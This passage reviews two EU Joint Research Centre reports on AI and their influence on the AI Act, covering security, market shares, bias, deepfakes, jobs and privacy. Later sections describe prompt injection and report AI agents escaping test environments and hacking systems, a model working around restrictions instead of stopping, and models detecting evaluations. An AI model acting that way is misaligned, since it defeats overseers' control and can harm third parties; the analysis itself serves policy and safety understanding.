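The report also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a safety certificate should expire, since a model that keeps learning from new data may behave quite differently after a few updates. Under the AI Act, certificates expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but this doesn't help with a model that changes every week. A more useful rule in the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, although changes that the developer planned and had assessed in advance don't count. Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate, because their developers are allowed to assess them themselves.

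### Did the report influence the law?

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out five weeks after the report and contains similar ideas. The Commission wanted high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their data or algorithms, and thought that systems that keep learning might need repeated assessment. The white paper cites other work by JRC scientists, including a paper on unfair predictions of reoffending, but not the report. The drafters had probably written most of the white paper before the report came out.

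The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act probably drew on the 2020 report. Article 15 of the proposal named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, the same three vulnerabilities that Hamon and colleagues had listed, in the same order. The first two are standard terms that any expert might have chosen, but "model flaws" is an odd, vague phrase, and its appearance at the end of both lists is unlikely to be a coincidence. The final Act adds poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality, and the 2020 report covers both. However, the footnotes in the opening sections of the *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, do not mention the 2020 report, although they cite the 2018 report on risks to fundamental rights and a different JRC report on the definition of AI.

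JRC scientists advised the Commission on the Act, so the wording could easily have come from the report or directly from its authors. Both texts could also have drawn on an earlier source. The report seems likely to have had some influence on Article 15, but the argument depends on the similar wording. The other three recommendations are too general for similarities to the Act to be strong evidence of influence, particularly as the GDPR already required impact assessments.

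### Reception and later work

At least one industry group read the report as a sign of coming law. CECE, the association of European construction-machinery makers, published a news item titled *European Commission’s technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*. Only the headline makes this suggestion, and the rest of the item is a neutral summary. CECE had a practical reason to be interested, as it was also following the EU's safety rules for machinery. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, includes the report by Hamon and colleagues in its library of research on standards.

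The report's own writers made the most use of it. With three co-authors, they returned to the problem of inadequate explanations in *Impossible Explanations?* (2021), a paper about an imagined AI system for diagnosing COVID-19. They concluded that the GDPR calls for several forms of explanation, depending on the audience, the timing and the level of risk.

All three also worked on self-driving cars. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day online workshop that the JRC held in March 2022. Kriston and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet developed a scientifically sound way to audit AI's driving decisions, and that regulators tested such vehicles as black boxes in a limited number of scenarios. The experts pointed out that situations that are hard for a human driver may be easy for a machine, and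 vice versa, so a test designed around people can mislead. Kriston and colleagues saw explainability as a practical way to check that a car passed a test because it recognised the danger and not because of some quirk of the test track. The programme also included talks on crash investigation, a subject the 2020 report could have covered more fully.

In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues argued that the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the Act applies to the whole AI system, so ordinary security measures around a vulnerable model can help to meet it. They also accepted that some types of model may not be secure enough for high-risk uses, a firmer conclusion than they had reached in 2020.

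### The forecasts in late 2026

Hamon and colleagues wrote that AI researchers agreed human-level intelligence was unlikely in the coming decades, but they gave no source. They considered current algorithms "far away" from human-level reasoning and did not expect them to replace human operators in the foreseeable future. The 2018 report had also put general AI several decades away.

Less than seven years later, these forecasts look poor. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026), a group of 25 Fields medallists, accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, though they criticised AI companies for pursuing them. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent in October 2025 matched or beat a human professional 2.5% of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported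 41.3% for its new model. The model still falls short on more than half of the projects, so it is not yet a general replacement for people, and the forecasts have not strictly failed. But "coming decades" was a bad guide for anyone planning a law that would take most of a decade to apply.

The report's warning about autonomy has held up better. Hamon and colleagues wrote that an AI system, whatever its specifications, could become harmful if people gave it autonomy without safeguards to monitor what it did. They added that designing systems to be safe in this situation was still a matter for research. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but cut off live internet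 access for all its internal evaluations.

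## The 2025 Generative AI Outlook Report

The JRC published the *Generative AI Outlook Report* on 13 June 2025. It has 76 authors, compared with three for the 2020 report, and covers a wide range of European policy questions about generative AI, from patents to children's rights. Its four editors, Elena Navajas Cawood, Michele Vespe, Alexander Kotsev and René van Bavel, are also authors. Kotsev and Vespe had already worked together on a JRC study of data sharing in Europe. Van Bavel is a behavioural scientist, which may explain why the report has a section on behavioural economics. Some authors had worked on the earlier reports, including Ignacio Sanchez, who co-wrote the 2020 one, and Giuditta De Prato, whose method the JRC had used to count AI players in 2018.

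The JRC presented the 162-page report in Brussels on the day of publication. According to Güell Paule's invitation, the event was to last an hour and three quarters. Commissioner Zaharieva opens her foreword by asking readers whether they can tell if generative AI wrote it. For the report as a whole, the editors used GPT@JRC, the centre's in-house platform for large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), to merge the authors' contributions and even out the style. They disclosed this and took full responsibility for the result.

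The report needed a stricter final check. Abendroth Dias and colleagues say large models have hundreds of trillions of parameters, which is at least a hundred times too high. They also use "Scaling Law" to mean a doubling of model size every six months, though in the technology chapter they correctly explain scaling laws as the finding that models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Some slips are inevitable with 76 authors, and outsiders can't tell whether a person or a program made them.

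After an introduction, the report has chapters on technology, the economy, society and regulation, followed by five sector studies on healthcare, education, science, cybersecurity and public administration. The conclusions take up one page. Most of the report reviews other people's research, and the authors don't claim it is definitive. The report is more original where the JRC collected its own data, but the quality of that work varies a lot.

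### Europe's 7%

The report's most prominent figures are the shares of the world's generative AI held by the EU (7%), China (60%) and the USA (12%). It is less clear what these are percentages of. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, a web article about the report, gives them as shares of "activities", while Abendroth Dias and colleagues give them as shares of players, the unit used in the 2018 count. An activity is one piece of a player's work, such as a paper, a patent application or an investment. The JRC counted over 72,000 players and 149,000 activities, so the two measures could give quite different results.

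The published percentages are probably shares of players rather than activities, which would give the EU about 5,000 organisations. According to the report, organisations had filed over 120,000 generative AI patents by 2024, and China's share of filings was 80%. If the JRC counted those filings as activities, Chinese patents alone would make up 96,000 of the 149,000 activities, or about 64%, which is more than the 60% that the Commission gives for Chinese activities of all kinds.

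| Measure | China | USA | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, 2009–2024 | 60% | 11% or 12% | 7% |
| First patent applications, 2009–2023 | 80% | 6% or 7% | 2% |
| Machines among the top 500 AI supercomputers | just over 200 | 134 | about 50 |

The American shares vary because the report's text and charts give different figures. The patent row counts only the first application for each invention, so an invention filed in ten countries counts once.

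The 7% can't be compared directly with the 25% of AI players that the JRC gave the EU in 2018, so the lower figure doesn't show that Europe has collapsed. The 2018 count covered all of AI, including, for example, an engineering firm that used machine learning to predict when a pump would fail, while the 2025 count covers only generative AI. If the Commission is right that the 7% refers to activities, the units differ too. The EU of 2018 also included the UK, which now has 2% of the players on its own. Brexit explains only a small part of the gap, since adding the UK back would raise the EU's share to just 9%. The narrower definition and the huge number of Chinese patents probably explain much more.

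Europe does better in research. It produced 21% of the world's papers on generative AI, more than 3,000 of them in 2023, according to the European Commission, and only China produced more. Europe is weaker in patents and investment. Abendroth Dias and colleagues write that American start-ups receive far more venture capital, but they give no American total. Their chart of venture capital in each EU country from 2009 to 2024 has a scale that stops at 200 million euros. The French company Mistral AI raised about 600 million euros in June 2024 alone, so the chart must leave out a great deal of money.

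As in 2018, the number of players is a poor guide to who leads. *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU*, a study from the EU's advisory European Economic and Social Committee, looked at the value chain and investment instead and found that the USA dominated. Abendroth Dias and colleagues accept that the USA is the centre of commercial innovation. One American machine, xAI's Colossus, had up to 200,000 AI chips, compared with 122,000 in all the EU's listed supercomputers.

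The JRC's consumer figures are more informative than its head count. It used web traffic data to measure which general-purpose chatbots people in the EU visited between April 2024 and March 2025. Four American services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity) and one Chinese service, DeepSeek, together had more than 90% of the visitors. These figures leave out sales to businesses, where European companies may do better.

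### Health, education and public administration

Of the industries the JRC compared, healthcare had the largest overlap with generative AI in the EU. JRC staff searched papers, patent applications and company descriptions for keywords from both fields. Almost 10% of the EU's generative AI activities also concerned healthcare, compared with just over 3% for the creative industries and 1.1% for retail. This is evidence of interest among researchers and companies, but it doesn't show that hospitals use the technology or that patients benefit.

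The JRC expects generative AI to bring earlier diagnosis and more personal treatment to healthcare, and warns that clinicians could lose skills. Some of the promised benefits have little to do with generative AI. Abendroth Dias and colleagues define it in contrast to predictive AI, but then credit it with finding patterns in large datasets and predicting how a disease will progress, which is a standard use of predictive AI. A health ministry that bought a chatbot because of this passage might not get these benefits.

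The Generative AI Outlook Report is more cautious about education. It describes software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises to each pupil, which could give many more children something like a private tutor. It also warns that pupils may use AI to finish tasks without learning anything, and says researchers still need to find out how much AI improves teaching. Many students lack digital skills. In 2023, 43% of those in the EU did not reach the basic level, and the EU wants this share below 15% by 2030.

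The JRC had identified more than 100 uses of generative AI in public administration, most of them still planned or in pilot projects, according to the JRC's *Доклад за перспективите на генеративния изкуствен интелект*, a one-page summary from Bulgaria's Institute of Public Administration. The promise of more efficient and responsive services was therefore largely untested. The JRC followed up in June 2026 with a separate study of generative AI in EU public administrations.

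Three quarters of staff at the JRC, itself a public body, used AI tools such as GPT@JRC, which runs in the centre's own data centre and does not share what people type with third parties. The JRC was also training managers and experimenting with AI research assistants. The report does not measure whether the work got better or faster.

Small companies were much further behind. The JRC looked at 176 case studies of small and medium-sized firms and found only a few that were adopting generative AI. One was FreezerData, a Dutch company that explored a virtual service mechanic because it could not find enough human mechanics.

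### An experiment on lending

The JRC tested for bias by asking a language model to decide who should get credit. Its researchers drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women for each of 17 professions from a collection of over 400,000 short biographies, paired them at random, and told the model to choose one person from each pair. They then repeated the test with names removed and pronouns made neutral, in case the men's biographies were stronger.

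The model favoured men by about 4%. In some professions with many women, such as nursing and teaching, it favoured women instead. The JRC concluded that the model was about as biased as traditional lending in the USA, where figures from 2022 also showed a gap of about 4%.

This comparison is shaky. The model had to pick one person from each pair, so a gap of four points could mean that it chose the man 52% of the time. A bank can approve both applicants or neither, so the same gap could mean that it approves 80% of men and 76% of women. The two gaps measure different things, and it is a coincidence that both are four points. Short biographies also lack most of what a lender needs, such as income and debts. The experiment shows that a model can treat people differently because of their gender when it has little else to go on, but not how the same model would behave with a full loan application.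 The JRC doesn't name the model, so nobody else can check.

The report's other evidence of bias mixes generative AI with older systems. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool and Meta's job advertising algorithm, which showed receptionist jobs in the Netherlands to women 97% of the time, were not generative. A more relevant UNESCO study found that language models produced sexist content in about 20% of text-generation tests.

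### Misinformation and deepfakes

Abendroth Dias and colleagues argue that generative AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, while checking them still takes time. One of their examples is Doppelganger, a campaign that copied the websites of real news organisations and public institutions. They write that such manipulation can change the outcome of elections, but don't name one where it did. They also call media and AI literacy the most effective defence, but don't cite a study comparing it with the alternatives.

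By late 2026 there was much more evidence that generative AI was being used in elections, but not that it affected them. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections, as Nieman Lab (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. The JRC had concentrated on foreign interference and fake accounts, but most of this money came from domestic political groups that were advertising openly.

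The evidence on sexual deepfakes was stronger from the start. In 2023, teenage girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo received fake nude pictures of themselves that other teenagers had made with AI. The report also cites Oxford researchers who found that people had downloaded deepfake generators almost 15 million times since late 2022, and that 96% of the models targeted women. EU lawmakers later banned apps that "undress" people in photographs. The ban took effect in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

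### Jobs and privacy

JRC researchers estimated which jobs AI affects most by linking the mental abilities that AI research concentrates on to the tasks that need them, and those tasks to the occupations that involve them. Teachers, for example, spend much of their time instructing people, which requires comprehension and expression, and a lot of AI research deals with both. They scored higher than 90% of workers. Cleaners scored low because much less AI research had dealt with physical movement.

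The scores are only relative, and a high one could mean that AI replaces teachers or that it saves them an hour of marking. The method also dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and does not cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Generative AI Outlook Report is fairly optimistic about productivity, citing a study of customer service in which AI tools raised output by 14% on average and by 34% for new and low-skilled workers.

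Later research on programmers suggests that such gains can be smaller when measured by finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Abendroth Dias and colleagues rely on Yu and Qi's *The impact of generative AI on employment and labor productivity* (2024), which found no significant fall in employment at large American companies after the launch of ChatGPT. That was reasonable evidence to cite in mid-2025, but it came from a period when AI agents could do far less.

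The privacy sections are among the report's best, because they explain a real legal dispute. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, since it isn't a database. If that is right, people can't use the GDPR to make a company correct or delete what a model has learned about them, and a company could lawfully use a model that someone else had trained on unlawfully collected data. Critics reply that the GDPR covers information about a person even if it is wrong or only probable.

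The answer matters to people like the user whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer, which led the Austrian privacy group noyb to file a complaint in 2025. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wants authorities to assess each case separately. Abendroth Dias and colleagues don't take a side, but they point out that it would be hard to get consent from everyone whose data is in a training set, which is why developers prefer to rely on their "legitimate interest" in using the data.

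### Prompt injection and AI agents

The cybersecurity section goes well beyond the 2020 report in its treatment of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a language model misbehave. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions, for instance by asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Some attackers use a second language model to write and improve these prompts. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model later reads for another user. The model may then send that user to a fraudulent site or leak their data.

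Indirect attacks are especially dangerous for agents, which read web pages and then act on what they find. The Generative AI Outlook Report hardly makes this connection. Its section on agents is mostly about liability, employment law and copyright, including the question of who is responsible when a system that acts independently does something wrong. The report recommends that the EU assess its liability rules and perhaps rethink them.

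The question of who would answer for the actions of AI agents became urgent within 18 months. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The JRC was right to raise the question, but its section on agents did not discuss how to contain them.

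### Testing models, and the missing risk

Abendroth Dias and colleagues are most critical of how generative AI is evaluated. They write that nobody fully understands what it can do in real conditions or how safe it is, and that this would be unacceptable in aviation or medicine. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, can measure the wrong thing, become too easy or reward cheating. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, can find flaws but can't prove that there are none.

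Later evidence supports this criticism. SWE-bench Verified was a leading benchmark of programming ability in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct answers.

The report comes closest to discussing dangerous capabilities when it describes "human uplift" studies. Researchers give one group ordinary tools and another the same tools plus an AI model, then check whether the model makes people better at causing harm. The technology chapter doesn't specify the kind of harm or mention biological or chemical weapons, the usual reason for these studies.

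The report gives even less attention to loss of human control, which appears in the section on media coverage. The JRC analysed 265,306 news articles for that section, and it lists machines that surpass human intelligence and might cause human extinction as one of the "dystopian" themes in the press. It criticises unreliable websites for dwelling on extreme scenarios and ignoring experts. But in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These experts may be wrong, but the JRC discussed their concern only as a theme in media coverage and did not examine the arguments for it.

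The omission is odd because EU law already covered the subject. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its recitals mention problems of human control. Abendroth Dias and colleagues say that developers of such models must identify and reduce systemic risks, but do not say what those risks are. Four weeks after the report came out, the Commission published a code of practice for these developers that named four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The JRC had covered the last two at length.

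The legal chapter touches indirectly on the control problem. One of the Commission's draft examples of prohibited AI is a system designed to detect when it is being evaluated and stop misbehaving until the test is over. The drafters seem to have had a dishonest developer in mind. By November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A regulator can't fully trust a safety test if the model may behave differently during it, even without being designed to.

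### Reception

The report spread quickly, mostly through copies of the Commission's publicity. *Generative AI set to transform EU economy but requires further policy action*, on a health management website, reprints the press release. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, posted much the same text three days after the launch as *The European Commission publishes the Generative AI Outlook Report 2025* (2025). Dublin Chamber's *New JRC report on Generative AI potential and risks* repeats the abstract for local businesses, and CEPIS's *New JRC Report Highlights Promise and Risks of Generative AI* summarises the report for Europe's associations of IT professionals. None of these pieces assesses the report's figures.

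The Commission's article presents the report as a source of insights for policymakers, but it may have done more harm than good on one point, because it gave the 7% as a share of activities to readers who would never open the report itself. Scholars had made little visible use of the report a year after publication. In June 2026, its entry in IDEAS, an online index of economics research, listed no works that cited it. However, IDEAS covers little outside economics, so it would miss most citations in law, computer science or education.
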